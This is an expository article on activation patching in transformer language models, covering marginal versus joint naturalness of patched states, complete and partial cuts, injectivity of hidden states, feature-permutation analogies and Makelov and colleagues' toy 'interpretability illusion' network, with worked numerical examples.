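# Joint and marginal naturalness of patched activations in transformers

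## Activation patching and two meanings of a natural activation

Activation patching is an experiment that tests which parts of a neural network's internal state cause a given output. A researcher copies some of that state from one run of the network into another and records how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two landmarks. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces the newly computed activation at one chosen place with the stored one, and lets the model continue. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation presumably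 carried information about which landmark was in the prompt.

The researcher alters the Colosseum run, called the base run, using an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, called the source run. Many papers use the terms corrupted and clean instead, or target and source.

Choosing the place takes some vocabulary. Language models of this type are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in every layer two sorts of component add something to them. Attention heads bring in information from the same position and earlier ones. The MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Because these components add to the vector and do not replace it, the vector is a running total, and researchers call it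 the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer l at position i computes

a(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + Attention(h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, i))

h(l, i) = a(l, i) + MLP(a(l, i))

where h is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. One trip from the input tokens to these scores is a forward pass.

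The equations also imply that overwriting h(l, i) changes position i in the layers above l and, through attention, the later positions in those layers. All other activations keep their values from the base run. The patched run is therefore a hybrid state, with parts from two different runs, and this causes most of the difficulties with activation patching.

### Kinds of patch, and how researchers score them

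A patch's site is the layer, token position and, where it matters, component where a researcher makes the patch. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation vector at a site. A single-position patch does this to the residual stream at one token and leaves the other tokens alone. A whole-component patch copies the full output of one attention head or MLP layer, at one position or all of them, while the rest of the residual stream keeps its base values. Researchers can also patch individual neurons, the single numbers inside an MLP layer. Some papers call the same operation an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two names as synonyms.

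A vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers usually carries much more than the one fact under study. There is a good deal of evidence that models represent features as directions in activation space, which need not line up with single neurons. This is the reason for subspace patching, which copies only the part of the vector that lies along chosen directions. In the notation of Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, slightly adapted, the patched vector is

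h_patched = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of P are the chosen directions, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. The formula subtracts the base vector from the source vector, keeps the part of the difference that lies along those directions, and adds it to the base vector. The part of the base vector at right angles to the chosen directions stays the same. If P has as many columns as the vector has entries, PPᵀ is the identity matrix and the formula gives whole-state patching. For a single direction v, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the same operation as h_base + (p_source − p_base)v, where p_source and p_base are the components of the source and base vectors along v.

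A researcher can choose P from the activations alone, for example by taking the average difference in activation between two classes of prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains P, adjusting its directions until patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Since Makelov and colleagues described an "illusion" in 2023, researchers have disputed whether the model uses directions found this way.

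To say how much a patch did, most studies use the logit difference, the score of one answer token minus the score of another. For the landmarks this is logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). Zhang and Nanda prefer it to the probability of "Paris" for two reasons. A component that raises every city name equally cancels out of the difference. And a probability cannot fall below zero, so when it is already close to zero in the base run, it hides components that work against the answer. Researchers often rescale the result so that 0 stands for the base run and 1 for the source run:

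(LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

Values above 1 or below 0 do occur. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes them as a sign that the site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a cruder measure. A hypothesis such as "this vector encodes the city" predicts an answer for every pair of prompts, and IIA is the share of patched runs that give the predicted answer. Suppose the logit difference is −3 in the base run, 4 in the source run and 0.5 after the patch, which is halfway between the two runs. If the study counts a success whenever "Paris" outscores "Rome", this patch counts the same as one that reaches 4. Both measures depend only on the output, so a patch can score well even if it creates an internal state that no prompt could produce.

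The result of patching also depends on the direction of copying. Researchers can copy activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted run (denoising) or from a corrupted prompt into a clean run (noising). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these are different tests. Denoising tests whether the copied activations are enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on them. If a later component requires two inputs at once, restoring one of them in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting one of them in a clean run breaks it. The results differ, even though the same component is patched, because the surrounding activations are different.

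### Marginal and joint naturalness

Liu and Chen (2026) write in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that researchers treat activation patching results as evidence about the mechanism a model uses on natural inputs, which assumes that the model could plausibly be in the patched state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call this assumption fundamental but often untested. They point to published experiments that multiply feature values by as much as fifteen. A model patched into a state that no prompt can produce might still behave much as it would in a natural state. But the patch might also set off computations that never happen in ordinary use, and the experiment would then measure something other than the mechanism the researcher wanted to study.

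The phrase "a state the model could be in" has two meanings, and a patch can satisfy one but not the other. Both are defined relative to a stated distribution of prompts.

- A patched value is marginally natural if it is typical of the values that its site takes on prompts from the distribution, looked at alone.
- A set of activations is jointly natural if some prompt from the distribution would produce all of them together.

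In practice, "produce" has to mean "come close to producing", because no finite sample of prompts will yield activations that exactly match a long vector. When a patch copies a whole vector from a source run on a prompt from the distribution, the model has computed that vector, so its marginal naturalness is seldom in doubt. The combination may still be jointly unnatural, because the patch places the vector alongside activations from a different prompt.

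Which activations belong to the set depends on the claim under test. They may be the directions of a single vector. A subspace patch takes some directions from the source and the rest from the base, and their sum may be a vector that never occurs at that site. The set may also be the components of one layer. Liu and Chen built a test case in which 128 neurons each stay within their usual range but their combination is unnatural. Or the set may include activations in different layers or at different token positions. Whole-state patching avoids unnatural combinations of directions within the patched vector, but combinations across layers or positions may still be unnatural. A claim that a patch "stays on distribution" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which activations it covers.

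In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two movie reviews, one favourable and one not, differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, patching just one of these words at layer 2 has roughly half the effect of patching every position in that layer, because the other word keeps its activation from the base run. If the stated distribution contains only reviews whose adjective and verb agree, no prompt in it produces this mixture. If it also includes reviews by people who loved a terrible film, some prompt comes fairly close. It probably does not match, because by layer 2 attention has already carried information from the earlier word into the vector of the later one, and in the patched run that information comes from the wrong review.

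A hypothetical example shows how far the two readings can differ. Suppose two activations x₁ and x₂ are jointly Gaussian over the stated prompts, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The base run gives (−1.5, −1.5) and the source run gives (1.5, 1.5). If a researcher patches only x₁, P in the formula above is the single column (1, 0)ᵀ and the patched pair is (1.5, −1.5).

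Each coordinate is ordinary. About 13% of real values lie further from the mean than 1.5 does. To judge the pair, one can use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in units of how much the data vary in each direction. With two standardised variables and correlation ρ it is

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the source pair (1.5, 1.5) this comes to about 2.3, and roughly a third of real pairs lie further out. For the patched pair it comes to 90, and under the Gaussian assumption about 3 in 10²⁰ real pairs lie further out. On prompts where x₂ is −1.5, x₁ averages about −1.43 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so a value of 1.5 is more than nine standard deviations above that average, which checking each coordinate separately would not have shown.

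The effect on the output depends on what the next component computes. If it takes the sum x₁ + x₂, it receives 0, the most typical value. If it takes the difference x₁ − x₂, it receives 3, although differences on real prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.32. A neuron that activates only when the difference exceeds 2 would stay off on practically every real prompt but activate in the patched run. Real activations are not Gaussian and have far more than two dimensions, so experiments are needed to tell whether a distance of this kind can identify misleading patches in a language model.

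Statisticians encountered the same problem earlier with model inputs rather than activations. A common way to measure how much a predictive model depends on a feature is to shuffle that feature's values across the dataset and see how much the predictions worsen. Each shuffled value comes from the data, but it may not fit the other features in its new row. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker and colleagues, 2019) argues that when features are correlated, shuffling forces the model to extrapolate to combinations unlike its data, and that this explains why the method overrates correlated features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions shuffled datasets that contain retired children. It also plots two uniformly distributed variables with a correlation of 0.95, for which an unrestricted shuffle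 scatters points far outside the original cloud. Its remedy is to choose each new value based on the other features in the same row. The equivalent for a patch would be to choose the new activation based on the rest of the base run, but this changes the experiment, since a patch is meant to bring in information that the base run lacks.

### Noise and token replacement

Unnatural states came to the attention of researchers who patch language models largely through Zhang and Nanda's 2023 comparison of two ways to make the base prompt. One method adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The other replaces the key tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Noise gives the model inputs unlike any text, so values in the base run are atypical even one at a time.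 With token replacement, the base run is an ordinary run on an ordinary prompt.

The choice between noise and token replacement changed the findings. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of prompts, the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject were patched five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a clue to where the model retrieves facts. With token replacement the peak nearly vanished, and across window sizes the noise peak was two to five times as high. Nobody knows the right answer for factual recall, so these results show that the methods disagree but not which is wrong. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated effect.

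Zhang and Nanda's second task is more informative because earlier research had already mapped the heads involved. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Token replacement and noise both detected only heads from the known circuit, though not the same ones. Under some metrics, noise made a head that earlier work had found helpful appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda then examined the Name Movers, the heads that copy a name into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement kept that pattern but swapped the two names. Noise left the attention divided, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, so it disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring the heads that steer the Name Movers brought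 the rescaled logit difference to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. They recommend token replacement wherever the prompts allow it, arguing that it keeps activations in distribution. This is true of the base run and the source run separately, but the patched run is a hybrid of the two. Suppose a researcher copies the Eiffel Tower vector into the Colosseum run at layer 10. By then, information about the Colosseum has had ten layers to reach the vector at the final token, "in", and the patch does not remove it. The layers above receive an Eiffel Tower vector at one position and a vector shaped by the Colosseum at another, a combination that no prompt about a single landmark would produce. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a failed patch does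 not prove a site irrelevant, since the copied value may be incompatible with its new context. But mixing runs does not always cause incompatibility. The patch that reached 1.04 also mixed two sentences, and the Name Movers' attention returned almost to its normal pattern.

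## Mathematical arguments: when natural parts form a combination no input produces

The prompt and weights determine every activation in a transformer's forward pass, and each layer is a function of the layer before it. Suppose a researcher copies the residual stream at every position of one layer from the source run into the base run. The layers above then receive the same input as in the source run, so the model gives the source run's answer. The layers below still hold base values, but these no longer affect the output. A combination that no input produces can therefore affect the output only if the patch leaves out part of the layer's state or joins pieces from several source runs.

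### Complete and partial cuts

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this observation into a proposition. They define a cut as a set of sites C for which the output depends only on the states at C and on side inputs that both runs share. The side inputs are the weights, the numbering of the positions and the attention mask, which controls which positions each token can read. Two kinds of cut are complete:

- All positions of one layer. This requires a model whose layers read only the layer directly below. The two prompts must also have the same number of tokens, aligned position by position, with the same padding (filler tokens that make prompts in a batch equally long).
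- The readout, which is the last layer's output at the last position. Only a final rescaling and the conversion into logits come after it.

Let z be the logit difference, source answer minus base answer. Replacing the whole prompt changes z by T = z(source) − z(base), the total effect. If G(C) is the change in z from whole-state patching at C, then for every pair of prompts and every complete cut

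G(C) = T

After the patch, the states at C are those of the source run, and the side inputs are the same in both runs. The output depends on nothing else, so it equals the source run's output. This equality is exact, so it can also be used to test patching code. If copying a whole layer does not reproduce the source output, either the code has a bug or one of the conditions fails. A condition fails, for example, when the prompts have different lengths, so their positions don't match one-to-one, or when a later layer also reads directly from a layer below the patch, so information from the base prompt bypasses the patch.

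A partial cut is a selection of positions from one layer that is not itself a cut, because the output also depends on the positions left out. Most published maps of where a model stores information come from patching a single position in a single layer, which is a partial cut. With a partial cut, G can differ from T and even exceed it. In the open model Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and the verb of a movie review together. The effect was 120.3% of T at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so a mixture of two reviews moved the answer further than the complete source review did. Whole-state patching did not exceed 100% in any of the other six models they tested this way.

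### A three-token example

This example uses a model with two layers and two three-token prompts, "Rome is in" (base) and "Paris is in" (source). *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) specifies that in a patched run the model computes each vector after the vectors it depends on, so we can trace the effects of a patch layer by layer.

In the table, each group of three letters gives the vectors at positions 1, 2 and 3. R is a vector from the Rome run, P is one from the Paris run, and M is one that neither run computed.

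| Copied from the Paris run | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | R R R | R R R | as in the Rome run |
| position 1, embedding | P P P | P P P | as in the Paris run |
| position 1, layer 1 | P R R | P M M | as in neither |
| position 3, layer 1 | R R P | R R M | as in neither |
| all positions, layer 1 | P P P | P P P | as in the Paris run |
| position 1, layer 2 | R R R | P R R | as in the Rome run |
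| position 3, layer 2 | R R R | R R P | as in the Paris run |

Replacing the embedding of "Rome" with that of "Paris" has the same effect as editing the prompt. The other two embeddings are identical in both runs, and nothing else has been computed yet, so all later activations match those in the Paris run.

This no longer works one layer later, because attention has already moved information about "Rome" into the vectors for "is" and "in", and a patch at position 1 does not change them. At layer 2, position 3 combines a Paris vector with two vectors that carry information about Rome. Patching position 3 at layer 1 gives the opposite mixture. Copying position 1 from the Paris run and positions 2 and 3 from a run on "London is in" would leave no base values in the layer, but it would still mix two prompts.

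At layer 2, the patch at position 3 is the readout cut, so it reproduces the Paris answer exactly. The layer is now a mixture of Rome vectors at positions 1 and 2 and a Paris vector at position 3, but no later computation uses the Rome vectors. Patching position 1 at layer 2 therefore doesn't change the answer.

The effect of a patch also depends on where the prompts differ. If the source prompt is "Rome is near", only the last token changes. The vectors at positions 1 and 2 depend only on "Rome is", which both prompts share, so they are the same in both runs at every layer. Copying position 3 at any layer therefore gives the complete source layer, and the patch is harmless. If the source is "Rome was in", copying only position 2 at layer 1 leaves position 3 with information about "is". Copying positions 2 and 3 together avoids this. In general, if the prompts first differ at position k,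 copying every position from k onwards in one layer is equivalent to copying the whole layer.

### Swapping coordinates inside one vector

The patches discussed so far copy whole vectors. Patching single neurons or chosen directions combines activations from two runs in one vector. Grant and colleagues prove that this vector can fall outside the set of natural vectors even when both runs are ordinary.

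Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around zero. The source run gives (r, 0) and the base run gives (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% further out than any natural point. For a general source point u and base point v, the patched point (u₁, v₂) lies outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². Such pairs always exist but need not be common. If both points are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, the patched point lies outside it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%.

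Their general theorem covers sets of any shape. A set of vectors is patch-closed if copying any selection of coordinates from one member into another always gives a member of the set. By the theorem, a set is patch-closed if and only if it equals the product set I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d, where Iᵢ contains all the values that coordinate i takes within the original set. The product set contains every combination of these values.

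A product set is clearly patch-closed. Conversely, suppose a set is patch-closed, and let t = (t₁, …, t_d) be any combination with each tᵢ in Iᵢ. For every i, some member of the set has i-th coordinate tᵢ. We start with a member whose first coordinate is t₁, then copy in the second coordinate from a member that has t₂ there, the third from a member that has t₃ there, and so on. Each resulting vector belongs to the set because the set is patch-closed, and the last one is t.

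If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, then each Iᵢ is an interval and the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Without convexity, a set closed under swapping coordinates must still be a product set, but it need not be a box. For example, swapping coordinates among the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) only ever gives one of the four. Grant and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write in their main text that coordinate patching causes trouble for every shape except such boxes. The axes are the directions a researcher patches, so a square turned by 45 degrees is not closed under swapping neurons but is closed under swapping along its own sides.

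The proof also works if each coordinate is the entire vector at one token position instead of a single number, which connects the theorem to the Rome and Paris example. If the stated distribution allows every sequence of three tokens, the embeddings form a product set, and patching one embedding always gives a possible prompt. From layer 1 onwards, the vector at position 3 depends on the tokens at positions 1 and 2, so its possible values depend on the vectors at those positions.

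The theorem covers which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. The two Gaussian activations in the earlier example can in principle take any pair of values, so their natural set is the whole plane, which is a product set, but swapping still gave an extremely improbable pair. If a researcher picks the base and source prompts independently, the copied part of the patched vector is statistically independent of the rest. The patched vectors then follow the natural distribution only if the two parts were already independent on natural inputs, which is a stricter condition than the natural set being a product set.

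### Hidden states determine their prompts

How far a mixture of positions is from a natural state depends on how much each vector retains about earlier tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, the function from prompts to the final layer's vector at the last position is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors. In that sense, the vector retains everything about the earlier tokens.

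The theorem assumes that the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common activation function GELU is real-analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

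The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. Because this function is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They switch off everything except the embeddings if the last tokens differ, and otherwise set one attention head to copy information from the first mismatch. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two vectors equal. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair has equal vectors is also zero. The proof then shows that gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with none, so the result still holds after training.

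They also searched for collisions in trained models. They made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts and found no pair whose vectors lay within 10⁻⁶ of each other, at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions.

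von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer. For a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or almost all weights make the layer injective. The first layer of a model with no position information would be a case of certain collision, because shuffling the earlier tokens would not change what attention computes there. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the weights and left the activations alone.

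The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers use finite precision, which matters for long prompts. The last vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, which at 32 bits each can take at most 2^131,072 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once the length passes roughly 7,700 tokens, so some long token sequences must share a last vector. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and this counting argument does not apply to a whole layer, because each extra token adds a vector. Von Strauss adds that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training steps, both of which are common.

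In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed ten-token prompts from the last-layer vectors of GPT-2 small, one position at a time, and recovered 97.5% of them exactly at their most thorough setting. An algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all of them in a comparison on 100 prompts. When a reconstruction got one token wrong, the mismatch with the true vectors spread to all later positions, and by the end of the prompt the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct reconstruction. A wrong token is therefore easy to detect in the vectors that come after it, if one knows what to compare them with.

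### What injectivity implies for patching

The vector at position i depends only on the first i tokens, so it is also the last vector of a shorter prompt that stops there. Injectivity therefore holds at every position, so each vector determines its own token and all the tokens before it. In the patch at position 1 of layer 1, the vector at position 3 comes from the Rome run, so any prompt that produces it must begin "Rome is in". But the vector at position 1 comes from the Paris run and requires a prompt that begins "Paris", so no prompt produces both vectors.

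The same reasoning works for any two prompts of equal length that first differ at position k. Suppose a patch copies whole vectors at some positions of one layer, above the embeddings, and that it includes some positions from k onwards but not all of them. Among those positions, a copied vector can only come from a prompt with the source's token at k, and an uncopied vector can only come from a prompt with the base's token at k, so no single prompt produces both. The patched layer is exactly natural only if the patch includes every position from k onwards, which produces the source layer, or none of them, which changes nothing.

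A vector determines all earlier tokens, and these determine all earlier vectors in its layer. If a later position keeps its base vector, any change at an earlier position, even along a single direction, gives a combination that no prompt produces. The last position is slightly less constrained, because the vectors before it fix every token except the last. It therefore has one natural vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a subspace patch there must produce one of these vectors exactly for the combination to be natural.

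Strict joint naturalness therefore fails for almost every partial patch between different prompts, so it is useless for telling good experiments from bad ones. Zhang and Nanda's patch that left the Name Movers' attention nearly normal almost certainly fails it too. Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as a sound basis for causal experiments, since the last vector keeps all the information about the prompt. For patching it is also a drawback, because every later vector keeps a trace of the token that the patch was supposed to replace. But that trace may be tiny, and injectivity does not imply that later layers use it.

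A useful standard has to be weaker, and there are two obvious ways to weaken it. One is to accept approximate matches, so that a patched state passes if it lies about as close to the states that prompts produce as those states lie to one another. This requires a measure of distance and a threshold, and neither follows from the theorem. The other is to count only what later layers read. The readout patch passes such a test, because the Rome vectors it leaves at positions 1 and 2 have no further use. The same idea applies within a vector. If W is the next weight matrix and v lies in its null space, then Wv = 0 and

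W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

so adding v to the state h changes nothing that W passes on. Grant and colleagues count such changes as harmless for many claims about a model, though not for claims about the individual multiplications inside W.

### Shuffled features, and the case for breaking dependence

Shuffling a feature keeps its marginal distribution but breaks its dependence on the other features. The dispute in statistics over this practice raises the question of whether an experiment should avoid unnatural combinations at all.

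Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, tested how well shuffling features ranks their importance, using simulated data with a known answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had weight 1, and only the first two were correlated with each other, at 0.9. Shuffling should have ranked these five equally. With random forests and small neural networks, it ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with weight 1.2. With linear regression, it gave the correct order. Hooker and Mentch prove that this is because, for a linear model with weight β on a feature x, the expected importance is 2β²Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², which does not involve the other features.

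Breaking the dependence between features is thus misleading only if the model behaves differently away from its data. A second simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. Random forests learned this correctly where there was data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, their predictions also varied with x₂, so shuffling x₂ made it appear to matter. Similarly, if everything after a patched site were linear, a patch would change the logits by the same amount whatever the rest of the state was. Transformer layers are not linear, so a patch's effect can depend on the rest of the state.

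*Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, applies the equivalent of shuffling inside a network by replacing a component's activation with the one it has on a randomly chosen input. One reason its appendix gives for doing this instead of inserting zero or the average activation is that those take the model off distribution "in an unprincipled manner". The replacement is marginally natural, but it is independent of the current prompt, just as a shuffled feature is independent of the rest of its row.

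Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which such a replacement can hurt performance. It deletes information about the current prompt, and it inserts other information, an effect they call spoofing. The inserted information may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict what the remaining components carry, which can put the model in a state it never encountered in training. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson replaced each component with the constant that hurts performance least. For the median component of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, this hurt performance only 17.7% as much as random replacement did. It hurt performance 88.9% as much as a patch from a prompt with the same wording and different names, so closely matched prompts seem to avoid most of the spoofing. Spoofing includes both effects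 of the inserted information, so these percentages do not measure contradiction alone.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend breaking the dependence between features when dividing a prediction among them. When some features are left out and averaged over, their values can be drawn to fit the known features (conditional), or drawn from their overall distribution regardless of the known features (marginal), which breaks the dependence.

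They illustrate the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. The second feature has no influence on the output. When both features are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to explain. With conditional averaging, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because x₁ must then also be 1. Learning x₂ after x₁ adds nothing. The Shapley value, a standard way to share out credit, averages over both orders and gives x₂ a credit of 1/4, half of the total. With marginal averaging, x₂ correctly gets zero.

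Janzing and colleagues explain this through the difference between observing a value and setting it. If X₁ and two other inputs, X₂ and X₃, determine an output Y, then setting X₁ to x₁ gives

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = ∫ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] p(x₂, x₃) dx₂ dx₃

The probability p(x₂, x₃) is not conditional on x₁. Intervening on X₁ cuts its link to the other inputs but leaves their links to each other intact. On this view, it is normal for an intervention to produce an unnatural combination.

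The argument also applies to patching. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are activations that are always equal on natural inputs, and later layers read only x₁. A researcher who uses only natural states has to change both together, will see the output change, and may attribute the change to x₂. Patching x₂ alone correctly shows that it has no effect. The functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give identical outputs on every natural input, so a researcher cannot determine which of them the network computes from natural states alone.

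The difficulty returns if we change the function slightly to f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)². Natural inputs have x₁ = x₂, so the second term is always zero on them. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0 while x₁ stays at 1 raises the output from 1 to 2. This correctly shows that the function depends on x₂, but the effect comes entirely from the second term.

Each side is right about its own question. Janzing and colleagues ask what a function depends on, which can be tested with any input the function accepts. Hooker and Mentch ask which features matter for the data at hand. A researcher who claims only that later layers depend on an activation can rely on a hybrid state. To claim that the model uses the activation on ordinary prompts, the researcher also needs evidence that later layers process the hybrid much as they process natural states. A better choice of prompts sometimes removes the conflict. If the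 stated distribution includes prompts on which x₁ and x₂ differ, a patch that makes them differ no longer creates an unnatural pair.

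## Small networks built to show the problem, and the dispute over them

If two activations vary together on every input a network accepts, no choice of prompts can separate them. Makelov and colleagues built a network like this in 2023. It takes one number as input and has three hidden units, and two different patches make it give the source run's answer. They regard one patch as faithful to the network's computation and the other as an "interpretability illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects this distinction, and the network is small enough to check both arguments by hand.

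### How one direction can join two unrelated parts

A patch along a direction v changes the output only if the base and source activations differ along v and moving the activation along v affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from different components of v.

Let u be a causally disconnected direction, meaning that no later computation reads it, and suppose the two runs differ along it by an amount D. Let d be a dormant direction. The two runs have the same value along d, but moving the activation along it would change the output. If u and d have length one and are at right angles, so does their scaled sum have length one:

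v = (u + d)/√2

The runs differ along v by D/√2, so the patch gives

h_patched = h_base + (D/√2)v = h_base + (D/2)u + (D/2)d

The next weight matrix W satisfies Wu = 0, so the patch changes its output by (D/2)Wd. Patching along u alone would do nothing because Wu = 0, and neither would patching along d alone, because the two runs have the same value along d. Patching along the sum of u and d uses the difference along u to move the component along d to a value it does not have in either run.

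The directions u and d need not have equal weight in v. For v = u cos α + d sin α, the shift along d is D cos α sin α, which is largest when α is 45 degrees. If DAS exploits such a pair, it should therefore give the two directions nearly equal weight.

Makelov and colleagues expect MLP layers to contain many such pairs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer's output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected. The matrix also has full rank, so for every direction in the residual stream, some hidden direction can write to it. This includes directions the layer does not write to on natural inputs. Makelov and colleagues report finding an illusory direction in this model.

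### Two patches with the same output

The three-unit network computes h = x·w₁ and y = w₂·h, with

w₁ = (1, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 2, 1)

An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x) and the output 2·0 + 1·x = x. Unit 1 equals the input but has an output weight of zero, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant. Unit 3 carries the input to the output, and Makelov and colleagues call it the faithful direction.

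The illusory direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2, the scaled sum of units 1 and 2. Patching along it from x′ into x gives

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, the same as after patching unit 3. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the patches compare as follows.

| Copied from the run on 5 | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| unit 3 (faithful) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
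| direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 (illusory) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| all three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying units 1 and 2 together has no effect, although the illusory direction lies in the plane they span. Copying both units sets unit 2 to zero, its value in the source run.

We can check whether the illusory patch is natural by splitting the state (3, 2, 1) as the patch does, into a value along the illusory direction and a remainder. The value is 5/√2, as in the source run, and the remainder is (0.5, −0.5, 1), as in the base run, so each part is natural on its own. But on every real input x, the value along this direction is x/√2 and the remainder is (x/2, −x/2, x). No input produces this combination, because a value of 5/√2 requires the remainder (2.5, −2.5, 5).

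The faithful patch gives (x, 0, x′). Units 1 and 3 are equal on every input, so no input produces this state either, unless x = x′. Joint unnaturalness therefore cannot be what makes one patch an illusion and the other faithful.

The natural states form the line through (1, 0, 1). The illusory patch lands closer to that line than the faithful patch does (about 2.45 away versus 2.83), so measuring how unnatural the states are does not help distinguish the two patches.

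Statistical dependence is another possible criterion. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) presents a method for finding subspaces with little mutual information between them, meaning that the value in one reveals little about the value in another. The paper argues that such subspaces can be recombined more or less freely, whereas the parts of the illusory split are strongly dependent. This criterion is a sensible way to avoid unnatural combinations, but in the three-unit network it would also rule out patching unit 3, because unit 3's value determines the values of the other two.

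### The null-space test and the reply

Makelov and colleagues propose a test that looks at the weights. It splits the direction into two parts at right angles:

v = v_null + v_row

Here v_null lies in the null space of the next weight matrix, and v_row lies in its row space, which contains the directions at right angles to the null space. The researcher then patches along v_row alone. If the effect disappears, the original patch depended on variation that does not affect the matrix's output, as happens in the illusion. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against an illusion. The researcher also compares how much natural activations vary along the two parts, since they should hardly vary along a dormant one.

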